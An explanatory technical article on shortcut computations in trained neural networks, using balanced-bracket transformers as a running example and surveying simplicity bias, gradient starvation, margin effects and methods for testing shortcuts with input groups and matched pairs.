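# Shortcut computations in trained neural networks and how to test for them

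## What it means for a network to settle an input by a shortcut

A shortcut computation is a simple check inside a trained neural network that decides, or nearly decides, the output for some inputs without the work the task generally requires. For example, a network that sorts strings of brackets into balanced and unbalanced ones can reject any string that begins with a closing bracket by checking only that symbol, but to accept one safely, it must read the whole string. The full computation is the procedure that gives the right answer on every input. A network may have learned both, or only the shortcut.

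People choose a network's training procedure, but they don't write the computations it learns, including any shortcuts. Training produces a large set of numbers, and people then have to discover how they work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the study of a network's internal computations in relation to its behaviour mechanistic interpretability. Shortcuts complicate that study because a researcher who examines a network only on inputs that a shortcut handles will describe the shortcut, and could easily mistake it for the whole mechanism.

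### The parts of a transformer

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it using weights fixed by training, and passes the result on. The numbers computed during a run are called activations. The final layer produces one score for each class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. A difference of zero gives each class 50%, and a difference of 5 gives the higher one about 99.3%.

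The transformer is the design behind today's language models. It cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and single brackets in the bracket task. Each token's position has its own list of numbers, the residual stream, which runs through all the layers. Every component reads from this stream and adds its output back into it. Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

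$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention heads of that layer have added their part. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) Because each layer only adds, the final stream is the sum of the input's own encoding and everything that any component has written. That makes it possible to ask how much a single component contributed to the logits, to take its contribution out, or to inspect the stream halfway up.

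Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions it can read from and uses them to average the information there. If a head weights every position in a string equally and counts an opening bracket as +1 and a closing bracket as −1, its output is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets, divided by the string's length. A single head can therefore compare the two counts. The other kind of component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately and can apply a threshold, for example to turn "the average is not zero" into evidence for "unbalanced". The classifier labels the whole string using the output at one position, usually that of a special token at the start or end.

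A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that someone claims to carry out a given behaviour.

### Brackets as a task with three checks

A string of brackets is balanced when every opening bracket has a closing partner further to the right and no bracket is left over, as in `(())()`. One can test for this with three checks:

1. The string starts with an opening bracket.
2. It has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
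3. No closing bracket comes before its partner. Reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for the count check and the ordering check. The paper studies 270 small transformers trained on brackets. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The count check is $o(n) = c(n)$, and the ordering check is $o(j) \ge c(j)$ for every $j$ from 1 to $n$. A string is balanced exactly when it passes both.

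The check on the first bracket is therefore redundant, because it never rejects a string that the other two checks would accept. If a string starts with a closing bracket, then $c(1) = 1$ and $o(1) = 0$, so the ordering check fails at the first symbol. The first check is also redundant in a procedure that reads from the right and requires that no stretch at the end of the string has more opening than closing brackets. If a string starts with a closing bracket and its counts are equal, the rest of the string has one more opening bracket than closing brackets, so the ordering check fails. If its counts are unequal, the count check fails. The first check still takes little computation, since it needs only one symbol, while the count check needs a total over the string and the ordering check needs a running total at every position.

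Two simple checks, comparing the bracket counts and looking at the first symbol, can rule out most random bracket strings as unbalanced. If each of 40 symbols is an opening or a closing bracket with equal chance, there are $2^{40}$ possible strings, about 1.1 trillion. Of these, $\binom{40}{20}$, about 138 billion, have equal counts, and by symmetry half of those start with a closing bracket. Only $\binom{40}{20}/21$ strings, about 6.6 billion (the twentieth Catalan number), are balanced.

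| Strings of length 40 | A shorter example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal counts | `(()` | 87.5% |
| Equal counts, starts with a closing bracket | `)()(` | 6.3% |
| Fails only the ordering check | `())(` | 5.7% |
| Balanced | `(())` | 0.6% |

These figures illustrate the task, but researchers trained and examined the running example, a small bracket transformer, on a set of strings with a much larger share of balanced ones.

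In the uniform mix, the count check and the first-bracket check together settle nearly 94% of strings, and only the remaining 6.3% need the ordering check. A network with just these first two checks would misclassify 5.7% of strings, while a program that ignores its input and always outputs "unbalanced" would misclassify only 0.6%. Accuracy is a poor guide to what a classifier computes when most inputs have the same label, so Li and colleagues made half of their training strings balanced.

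### Sound and unreliable shortcuts

A shortcut is sound if it gives the right answer on every input it applies to. For example, a network that checks whether brackets are balanced can classify any string that starts with a closing bracket as unbalanced. This follows from the definition of balanced brackets, so it stays true however the data changes. An unreliable shortcut depends on a correlation in the training data and fails when that correlation no longer holds.

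*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example of the unreliable kind. The researchers trained a plain three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it fell to random guessing when the researchers removed the link between location and class, because it had learned the objects' locations and not their shapes. The researchers intended it to classify by shape, but at least two other rules also fitted the training pictures: classifying by location, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

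Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by which data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules work on the training data but fail on new data from the same source. The rules they call shortcuts work on both but fail on data that differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule works on all three. In one of their real-world examples, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital system, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

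This definition treats every shortcut as a fault. That is reasonable for people who worry about a network's errors, but too narrow for anyone who wants to know how the network arrives at its outputs, because even a check that never errs can bypass the full computation and hide it.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition, and proposes one that compares two features by how the model performs on inputs where they conflict. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) instead splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, but it carries no such information once the predictor is in use. Read strictly, this definition excludes the stars and moons example, because shape alone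 already determines every label in the training pictures and location adds no information.

The same feature can support a reliable shortcut for one answer but not for the other. Unequal counts prove that a string is unbalanced, but a string with equal counts can still be unbalanced if its symbols are in the wrong order. Li and colleagues built their training set so that every string either passed both the count check and the ordering check or failed both, so the rule "equal counts, so balanced" was always correct on such data. They then tested the trained models on strings that had equal counts but failed the ordering check, and 66 of the 270 models labelled every one of these strings balanced.

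Another 18 models judged strings in the same test by the first bracket, outputting "balanced" for an opening bracket and "unbalanced" for a closing one. They scored about 55% because about 55% of the test strings began with a closing bracket. A string that begins with a closing bracket is always unbalanced, but one that begins with an opening bracket is not always balanced. These models cannot have been using the rule on strings like those in training, because it would have misjudged half of the unbalanced ones, and all the models were at least 99% accurate on such strings. So a network can have a shortcut that determines its output on unfamiliar inputs without affecting its accuracy on familiar ones.

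Outside formal tasks, sound shortcuts are rare. A language model that classifies film reviews may rely on actors' names, which can give the wrong answer because good actors also appear in bad films.

### Coverage and reliance

Coverage and reliance both help describe a shortcut, and they are easy to confuse. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the shortcut's condition holds. Reliance is how much the network's output changes when the shortcut's signal changes and everything else stays fixed.

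A cue's coverage is a property of the data, so one can measure it without examining the network. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) measured it for a test in which a model must pick which of two statements links a reason to a claim. They counted a word as an applicable cue when it occurred in only one of the two statements. The word "not" was applicable in 64% of cases, and the statement containing it was correct in 61% of those. Niven and Kao call the second figure the cue's productivity. With two options, a cue is useful to a model if its productivity is above 50%. In the training set, "not" had 66% coverage and 65% productivity. In the test set, its coverage rose to 77% but its productivity fell to 52%, barely better than chance.

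For random strings of length 40, the rule "starts with a closing bracket" has a coverage of 50% and is always right. Most of the strings it covers also have unequal counts, so the count check would reject them too. Only 6.3% of all the strings start with a closing bracket and have equal counts, and the ordering check would reject those. A network could therefore get every string that starts with a closing bracket right without relying on the first bracket as such. High coverage creates an opportunity for a shortcut, but correct outputs alone cannot show whether the network relies on it.

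Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, measured how much models relied on a shortcut by training them on artificial data with a shortcut feature and a core feature that predicted the class better. They then ran each model on 900 probe points that paired 30 values of one feature with 30 values of the other. They scored how closely the model's decisions followed the shortcut feature and subtracted how closely they followed the core feature. From this score they subtracted the same score for the statistically best classifier, and they called the result the shortcut bias. They made this second subtraction because the two features were correlated in the data, so even the best classifier makes some use of the shortcut feature, and some reliance on it is not an error.

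Such a grid is possible only where the features vary independently, and in bracket strings they don't. Reversing the first bracket also changes the counts of opening and closing brackets, and restoring the counts means changing another bracket, which may disturb the order. Changing one feature while holding everything else fixed therefore requires changing the signal inside the network instead of the string.

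### Two senses of "early"

People naturally describe a shortcut by saying that the network settles the input early. This can mean two things, neither of which implies the other. The network may compute the answer at an early layer, so that the residual stream already contains it and the remaining layers don't change it. Or the answer may depend on only a small part of the input, such as the first bracket.

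A transformer processes all positions in parallel in every layer, so it can check the first bracket in any layer. In the trained bracket transformer, which has three layers, heads in the second and third do this check. A head in the first layer can compare the counts of opening and closing brackets, even though that comparison depends on the whole string. Using a shortcut and finishing early probably seem to go together because a person reading from left to right sees the first bracket first and can stop there.

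A shortcut does not reduce the amount of computing the network does. As Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues (2020) point out in *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?*, an ordinary deep network makes a prediction only after running its full stack of layers. It runs the same layers for `)()(` as for a string that takes the full computation. The shortcut is short in the sense that a simple calculation on little information would suffice, but the network still performs all its other calculations.

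An early-exit network can stop computing before its final layer. It has extra output layers at intermediate points and halts as soon as one gives a sufficiently confident prediction. Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits*, describe the usual signs of confidence as a high probability for the top class or a low entropy, which means that the probabilities concentrate on few classes. A common way to train such a network is to minimise the loss (the measure of error) at the final output plus a weighted sum of the losses at all the exits. This training pushes the answer towards the lower layers. Püttschneider and colleagues prove that, if the achievable loss falls exponentially with depth, the number of outputs whose training loss exceeds a given level has an upper limit that does not grow with the depth of the network. The result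 does not carry over to ordinary networks, because their training does not include losses at intermediate exits.

In a LessWrong post, Karthik, Liza and colleagues fitted a 28-layer language model with small exit heads at every fifth layer. When the model exits, it stops writing to its residual stream, and the frozen stream goes straight to the final step that picks the next token. On 50 school mathematics questions, 47% of tokens exited early in the setting they preferred, but most of these exits came at layers 20 to 25, and the saving in depth was only 6.4%. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) reports that successive generations of models have become less suited to the technique, though it finds more promise in large dense transformers, which use all their weights on every token.

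One argument for early exits is overthinking, a failure in which a network's lower layers already support the right answer for an easy input but later layers make it worse. *Conditional computation in neural networks* (2024) notes that accuracy can fall with depth on particularly easy inputs. A researcher can also attach an extra output to an inner layer of an ordinary trained network and may find the correct answer there, but the layers above still run and can overturn it.

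## Why training produces shortcuts, and where to expect them

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly changes every weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on some labelled examples. The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so a correct answer from a simple check lowers it as much as the same answer from the full computation. The simple check also usually becomes useful earlier in training.

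### How a solved example loses its influence

Let $z$ be the bracket classifier's logit for "unbalanced" minus its logit for "balanced", so that the probability it gives to "unbalanced" is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Let $y$ be 1 for an unbalanced string and 0 for a balanced one. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is

$$L = -y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p),$$

and its derivative with respect to $z$ is simply $p - y$. For any weight $\theta$ in the network, the chain rule then gives

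$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = (p-y)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}.$$

The factor $\partial z/\partial\theta$ measures how strongly that weight affects the output on this string. The factor $p-y$ is the error, which is the same for every weight in the network.

An untrained network gives the unbalanced string `)()(` a probability of about 0.5, so the error is 0.5. If the first-bracket check then raises $z$ to 5, the error shrinks to 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The ordering check would also have rejected this string, but the same error multiplies the update to every weight in that check. The string now has almost no effect on the ordering check, even if that check is only half formed.

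Over a whole training run, this typically leads to the following sequence:

1. At first, the errors are large on all strings. A check on one symbol needs only a few weights to change, and it pushes the output the same way on every string it covers, so its updates add up. The ordering check needs several components to work together, and improving one of them does little while the others are still random. If an output depends on the product of two weights that both start at 0.01, each receives a gradient one hundredth the size of the gradient for a weight that acts on the output directly.
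2. The cheap check grows, and the errors on the strings it covers fall towards zero.
3. The strings it doesn't cover still have large errors, so they now dominate the gradient. If they need the full computation, the network learns it mostly from them.
4. Once the full computation works, a sound check stays in place. It never pushes an output the wrong way, so no training example produces a gradient against it.

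Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, doesn't necessarily remove the redundant check either. If two checks each add the value of one weight to $z$, reaching $z = 5$ with only one check gives a penalty of $5^2 = 25$, while using both equally gives $2 \times 2.5^2 = 12.5$.

Even rare exceptions can weaken an unreliable shortcut, unless the network fits them in some other way, such as by memorising them. When a check pushes $z$ to 5 in the wrong direction, the error on that example is 0.993, about 150 times the error when it pushes $z$ equally far in the right direction.

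For the bracket models of Li and colleagues, the count check gave the right answer on every training example, so counting alone could bring every error close to zero. Yet only a minority of the models later accepted every badly ordered string with equal counts. We can therefore use this argument to identify a tendency, but not to predict what any one network will learn.

### Simplicity bias

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured the extent of the preference for simple features. They counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if one class always has positive values and the other negative values, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands.

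They built data with 50 features, one simple feature of the single-cut kind and 49 complex features of the five-band kind. Each feature alone was enough to classify every example. After training, they randomised some features to break their link with the label. Randomising the simple feature reduced the networks' ability to tell the classes apart to chance, while randomising the 49 complex features left it perfect and barely changed the logits. The result held even with 249 complex features and one simple one. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones, so the complex features were not too hard to learn.

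The same thing happened with images that had a handwritten digit at the top and a photograph of a car or a truck below. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature less reliable, so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy while each complex feature still allowed 100%. The networks kept relying on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data, but they scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training data. They had probably memorised many of the exceptions, which would have removed the errors that could have led them to learn a better feature.

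Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such experiments use partly artificial data because the field lacked a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They give such a definition and show that networks with one hidden layer have the bias. It is less clear how extreme the bias is in large networks trained on natural data.

The experiment with 50 perfect features applies directly to sound, redundant shortcuts, since the simple feature was always right. But it predicts that a network will use only that feature. A bracket network can't use only the first bracket and stay accurate, because the first bracket determines the answer for only some strings. Simplicity bias explains why a simple check appears, but not how the network comes to use it alongside a full computation.

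### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is a more specific account of how one feature holds back another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for when the most frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues developed a theory of it for cross-entropy loss in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

Their simplest experiment used two classes of points on a plane and a network with 500 hidden units. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not bring back the curved boundary.

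For the theory, Pezeshki and colleagues approximated a very wide network by one whose output is linear in its weights. They split its behaviour into separate directions, which they call features. Feature $j$ has a strength $s_j$, and $z_j^*$ is the network's response to it at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

which means that strengthening feature 1 leaves the network responding less to feature 2. They prove this for two features that overlap in the training examples, where feature 1 is the stronger. The proof makes no assumption about whether the stronger feature is reliable outside the training data, so it applies to sound and unreliable shortcuts alike.

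They also proposed a remedy, spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits. The penalty discourages large logits, so some error remains on every example, and examples the network already classifies correctly keep contributing to the gradient.

The researchers tested spectral decoupling on the task of telling low handwritten digits from high ones, with each digit coloured red or green. Colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy on the test, and spectral decoupling gave 68.4%. These figures need careful reading because the researchers chose the settings using the test data and had made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour predicted the labels better than shape did during training, so a network that relied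 on colour had not simply missed a more predictive feature.

In a follow-up test, the researchers removed the digits and left only the colours. The ordinary network and the one with spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both had learned to classify by colour. Spectral decoupling had made the network use shape as well, but it had not removed the colour shortcut. Good performance on inputs where a shortcut fails therefore does not show that the shortcut is gone.

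### Availability and large margins

Hermann and colleagues separate two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They define a shortcut as a feature that is more available but less predictive than the core feature. In their experiments, linear models showed relatively little bias towards the shortcut, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias.

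Their definition explains why networks adopt unreliable shortcuts, because it describes a trade-off between ease (availability) and accuracy. For a check that is sound, only the availability part applies. Researchers can estimate availability before training. Shah and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training made networks rely more on features that researchers could already partly read from an untrained network.

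The margin account starts from a different property of gradient descent. Linear networks trained by gradient descent on separable data provably approach the classifier with the largest margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't Blame Dataset Shift!* that this tendency can produce a shortcut even when the intended feature determines every training label and the shortcut adds no information.

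A small calculation shows how. Suppose a linear classifier with no constant term has these features to work with:

- a core feature that is always +1 for one class and −1 for the other
- a shortcut feature that is +10 or −10 and matches the class in all training examples but one
- a smudge with the value 10, which appears only in that exceptional example, a member of the positive class

A classifier that uses only the core feature is right on every example, with a margin of 1. The largest-margin classifier is also right on every training example, with a margin of about 4.6, and gives the core feature a weight of 0.048, the shortcut 0.095 and the smudge 0.190. But on a new positive example where the shortcut points the wrong way and there is no smudge, its score is $0.048 - 0.95 = -0.90$, so it predicts the wrong class. If each exception has its own smudge, the classifier needs at least 25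 exceptions in the training data to get new ones right.

The same reasoning applies to sound shortcuts, and is simpler because the network has no exceptions to fit. If two features always match the class and one is three times as large as the other, the largest-margin classifier uses both, and the larger one contributes 90% of the score. Of these accounts, this one best explains why a network would keep a redundant check alongside the full computation.

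### When the full computation is out of reach

In the cases so far, the network could have learned the full computation but learned something easier. In other cases, it has too few layers to carry out the full computation on all of its training examples. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies this using graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. A transformer had to decide whether a path connects each pair of points.

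The full computation extends the known paths layer by layer. In the simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analysed, each layer multiplies together three copies of its input. If the network's input records paths of one step, the first layer can find paths of up to three steps, the second up to nine, and layer $L$ up to $3^L$. The limit applies to the graph's diameter, the length of the longest shortest path between connected points, rather than to its number of points. They prove that a network with $L$ layers can handle every graph of diameter up to $3^L$, and that one with no negative weights must fail on some graph whose diameter is one step longer. Networks trained with negative weights allowed showed the same cutoff.

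The shortcut is to predict that two points are connected if both have many lines attached. This works well on typical random graphs but fails on graphs made of two separate, dense clusters. Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 points, and the networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But they got almost no graphs completely right when each was made of two separate chains of ten points, although no path was longer than nine steps.

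The researchers traced this to the training data. In the simplified transformer, the weights split into one part that extends paths and another that counts lines. Both grow early in training. After that, two kinds of graph pull in opposite directions:

- In a graph with separate pieces, counting lines wrongly connects points in different pieces, and the resulting errors shrink that part of the weights.
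- In a connected graph whose paths are too long for the network, only counting lines can give the right answer for distant points, so these graphs strengthen it.

When Ye and colleagues trained only on graphs within the limit, the path-extending part ended up making up almost all of the weights. Ordinary two-layer transformers trained this way also succeeded on the separate chains. Including a few graphs beyond the limit did little harm, but making the training graphs too easy caused problems. One-layer networks trained on graphs with diameters of at most two failed on paths of three steps, even though one layer is enough to handle them.

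This account explains only unreliable shortcuts. Training removes the line-counting rule because the rule sometimes gives wrong answers. A sound check produces no such errors, so training on easier examples would create no pressure to remove it.

### Shortcuts that save steps

Research on transformers also uses "shortcut" in another sense. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) studied finite automata, machines that read a sequence one symbol at a time and move between a fixed number of states. The obvious way to process $T$ symbols takes $T$ sequential steps. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of sequential steps grows more slowly than $T$.

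For example, one can tell whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s by flipping a switch at each 1, or by adding up all the 1s and checking whether the total is odd. The second method needs far fewer sequential steps because the additions can be done in parallel, and it is right on every sequence, unlike a check that covers only some inputs.

Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of the input length, $T$. The network can combine neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 symbols. For a large class of automata, the number of layers need not grow with $T$ at all. This helps to explain why a transformer can use a count over a whole string as a check without needing many layers.

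The parallel solutions that networks learned were less reliable than the ones in the proofs. Liu and colleagues trained a transformer to tell whether the number of ones was odd in sequences of 40 symbols, about half of them ones. Its accuracy dropped when the number of ones moved away from 20. They suspected that it was partly guessing the number of earlier ones from a symbol's position. Randomly shifting the position labels during training made it much better on sequences with few ones, which supports this. The parallel computation therefore apparently included an unreliable shortcut of the ordinary kind. When the researchers trained the network to write out each intermediate state and attend more to recent symbols, it handled all the proportions of ones but lost the speed of the parallel method.

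Training can also move from a superficial fit to a full computation without such help. van Rossem and Saxe (*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, 2025) trained a recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time, on the same odd-or-even task with sequences of up to ten symbols. At first, the network represented each training sequence separately. Around the time the training loss reached zero, it began to merge the representations of sequences that required the same answers whatever symbols followed. It ended with a finite set of states and was correct on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols. Their theory predicts such merging only when there is enough data and the initial weights are small.

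### When the training data leave room for another rule

In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) tested how much of a rule can be hidden from a network before it fails to infer the hidden part. Gray trained two-layer transformers to predict how a row of 101 binary cells changes over time. A fixed table gives each cell's next value from the pattern of cells around it. For some patterns, Gray left the network's prediction out of the loss, but a wrong prediction there could still cause errors one step later at positions included in the loss.

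On a rule with 32 patterns, eight of them hidden, networks trained to predict a single step got 63.1% of the hidden cases right, about the same as always guessing the more common answer. Networks trained to predict four consecutive steps got 96.7%. But even with four steps, accuracy was only 65.5% when Gray rounded each intermediate prediction to 0 or 1 before feeding it back in. The data still contained the necessary information, but it no longer reached the weights reliably during training.

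The number of hidden patterns also mattered. All ten runs succeeded with 14 of the 32 patterns hidden, but none did with 16 hidden. On another rule of the same size, whose visible patterns reveal more about the hidden ones, accuracy was still 97.1% with 24 hidden. A network can therefore learn a shortcut when the visible examples do little to constrain the hidden ones, and the share of hidden cases is only a rough guide to how much they are constrained.

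In a second experiment, networks learned to identify and apply pairs of operations on whole numbers. Gray held out one of the 49 possible pairs each time. Accuracy on the pairs in training was always between 88% and 94%, but accuracy on the missing pair ranged from about 9% to 73%. It was 28.2% for a right shift, which discards a number's last binary digit, followed by XOR, which compares two numbers digit by digit. Gray attributes this to the discarded digit, which makes different inputs look alike, so an approximate rule can fit the training examples. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a simple program that estimated each operation from the same examples and then tried every pair scored 99.8%. The examples contained enough information for a method that knew the form of the task, so part of the problem must lie in which solutions gradient descent finds.

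### Evidence that would separate the accounts

The margin account and simplicity bias seem to contradict each other. Under the margin account, training favours large margins, but Shah and colleagues found that reliance on the simplest feature left very small ones. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that the two are compatible, because the theorems concern margins among the network's internal activations, and a large margin there can accompany a small one in the input. To test which property matters, one could vary a feature's size while keeping the number of cuts it needs fixed, and then do the reverse. Reliance that follows size would support the margin account, while reliance that follows the number of cuts would support simplicity bias.

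Another disagreement is over the loss. Pezeshki and colleagues focus on cross-entropy, and note that with a squared-error loss the features of a linearised network train independently. But the proof by Shah and colleagues uses the hinge loss, whose gradient is exactly zero once an example is right by a sufficient margin, so cross-entropy is not necessary for a network to ignore the harder feature. Training the same network with squared error would show whether a fading gradient is necessary. If the network still ignored the harder feature, gradient starvation could not be the whole cause.

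Exceptions to a shortcut do not always remove it. They failed to remove the simple feature in Shah and colleagues' experiments, but errors on separate pieces of a graph did remove the line-counting rule in Ye and colleagues' experiments. Memorisation may explain the difference, since Ye and colleagues' theory averages over all possible graphs and so leaves no individual examples to memorise. Training Shah and colleagues' networks on fresh examples at every step would test this explanation. If memorisation kept the shortcut in place, the networks should then learn the more reliable features.

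It is often more useful to know whether a particular network was unable to learn the full computation or could have learned it but learned the shortcut instead. Retraining the same network on data without the shortcut can help distinguish the two cases. If it then learns the full computation, it had enough capacity all along. If it still fails, but succeeds with more layers or on shorter examples, insufficient depth was probably the obstacle.

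### A checklist before examining a network

In the data, a shortcut is more likely when:

- a check on one symbol, one total or one conspicuous part of the input settles a large share of the examples
- the easy feature is larger or more frequent than the one the task requires
- examples on which the cheap check and the full computation disagree are missing, or few enough to memorise
- many examples need more steps than the network has layers to carry out
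- one group of inputs is much harder than another, which *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found can cause harm even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut

In the loss:

- the gradient fades once an answer is right, as with cross-entropy and the hinge loss, and no penalty on large logits counteracts this
- only the final answer counts, with no supervision of intermediate steps

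In the architecture:

- the network can compute the cheap check in a single layer, as a transformer can with an average over the whole string, while the full computation needs several components to develop together
- the network is large enough to memorise the exceptions
- the network has too few layers for the longest examples

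## Listing candidate shortcuts and testing them on chosen inputs

A researcher can start looking for shortcuts with nothing but a network's inputs and outputs. The idea is to list the shortcuts the network could have learned, build inputs on which they lead to different answers, and compare those answers with the network's own. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write the task as a set of separate checks.
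2. For each label, list cheap conditions that imply it or only tend to accompany it in the training data.
3. Cross each condition with the correct label, so that it points to the right answer on some test inputs and to the wrong one on others. Inputs that pass and fail the same checks form an input group.
4. Measure the network's accuracy and confidence in each group separately.
5. Build matched pairs of inputs that differ only in the condition, and count how often the output changes.

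Researchers test only the shortcuts they list, so a long list is better than a short one. For film reviews, the list might include shortcuts based on actors' names, review length or the word "not".

### Input groups for brackets

The three bracket checks have eight combinations of pass and fail, but only six can occur, because a string that starts with a closing bracket always fails the ordering check. The table shows each combination's share of random strings of length 40, and the answers of two hypothetical networks that each use a single check.

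| Example | First bracket | Counts | Order | Share | Answer from counts alone | Answer from first bracket alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | pass | pass | pass | 0.6% | balanced | balanced |
| `())(` | pass | pass | fail | 5.7% | balanced (wrong) | balanced (wrong) |
| `)()(` | fail | pass | fail | 6.3% | balanced (wrong) | unbalanced |
| `((()` | pass | fail | pass | 11.9% | unbalanced | balanced (wrong) |
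| `()))` | pass | fail | fail | 31.8% | unbalanced | balanced (wrong) |
| `)))(` | fail | fail | fail | 43.7% | unbalanced | unbalanced |

The two networks disagree on three groups, which is enough to tell them apart. Both get `())(` wrong. A network that rejected a string if either check failed would make mistakes only in that group.

Strings that have equal counts but fail the ordering check are easy to produce. Li and colleagues shuffled equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and discarded any balanced strings. They also found that networks trained with the same settings, but with different initial weights or a different order of training examples, could differ in accuracy by more than 90 percentage points on these strings. A result therefore applies to the network tested, not to every network trained the same way.

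For confidence, the difference between the logits is a better measure than the probability, because probabilities bunch together near 100%.

### How many inputs each group needs

Suppose a network is right on 90% of one group and 80% of another. A researcher wants to detect this at the usual 5% level, which means a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The usual target for power, the chance of detecting a real difference, is 80%. The standard approximation for the number of inputs in each group is

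$$n = \frac{(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies, and the $z$ values, 1.96 and 0.84, come from the normal distribution. This gives

$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times (0.09+0.16)}{0.1^2} = 196,$$

or about 200 inputs in each group. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680. If the group with 90% accuracy is so large that its accuracy is practically known, its term drops out and the other group needs only about 125.

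Comparing every pair among six groups takes 15 comparisons. At the 5% significance level, these would produce 0.75 false alarms on average if the groups didn't differ. It is better to decide beforehand which comparison matters, or to use a stricter level.

A random test set may contain far too few inputs on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. In natural language inference, for example, a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answer "yes" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. In MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, they found 2,158 such pairs for which this rule gives the right answer and 261 for which it gives the wrong one.

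The 261 exceptions make up about one in 1,500 pairs. A random test set of 1,000 similar pairs has an even chance of containing none, and collecting 200 exceptions would take about 300,000 pairs. A model that got every exception wrong would lose less than 0.07 percentage points of accuracy. In the bracket experiments of Li and colleagues, which *Patterning* (2026) repeats, the ordinary test set contains no examples from the deciding group.

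Models with similar test scores can therefore use different computations. Two toy transformers learned to continue strings made of one six-letter block repeated four times. On random test strings, the one-layer model had a loss of 1.24 and the two-layer model 1.40. They then received strings with two different blocks in a row, which never occurred in training. When the string went on to repeat the second block, the one-layer model's loss was 0.73 and the two-layer model's was 6.42. When it repeated the first block, the losses were 0.99 and 0.73. The two-layer model apparently copied from the first block it had seen, while the one-layer model favoured the most recent one. Both methods work on the training strings because all the blocks within each string are the same.

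### Matched pairs

Groups of inputs can differ in more than the condition of interest. For example, strings that start with a closing bracket might also be longer. Matched pairs, each made of an input and a copy with the smallest edit that changes the condition, avoid much of this problem.

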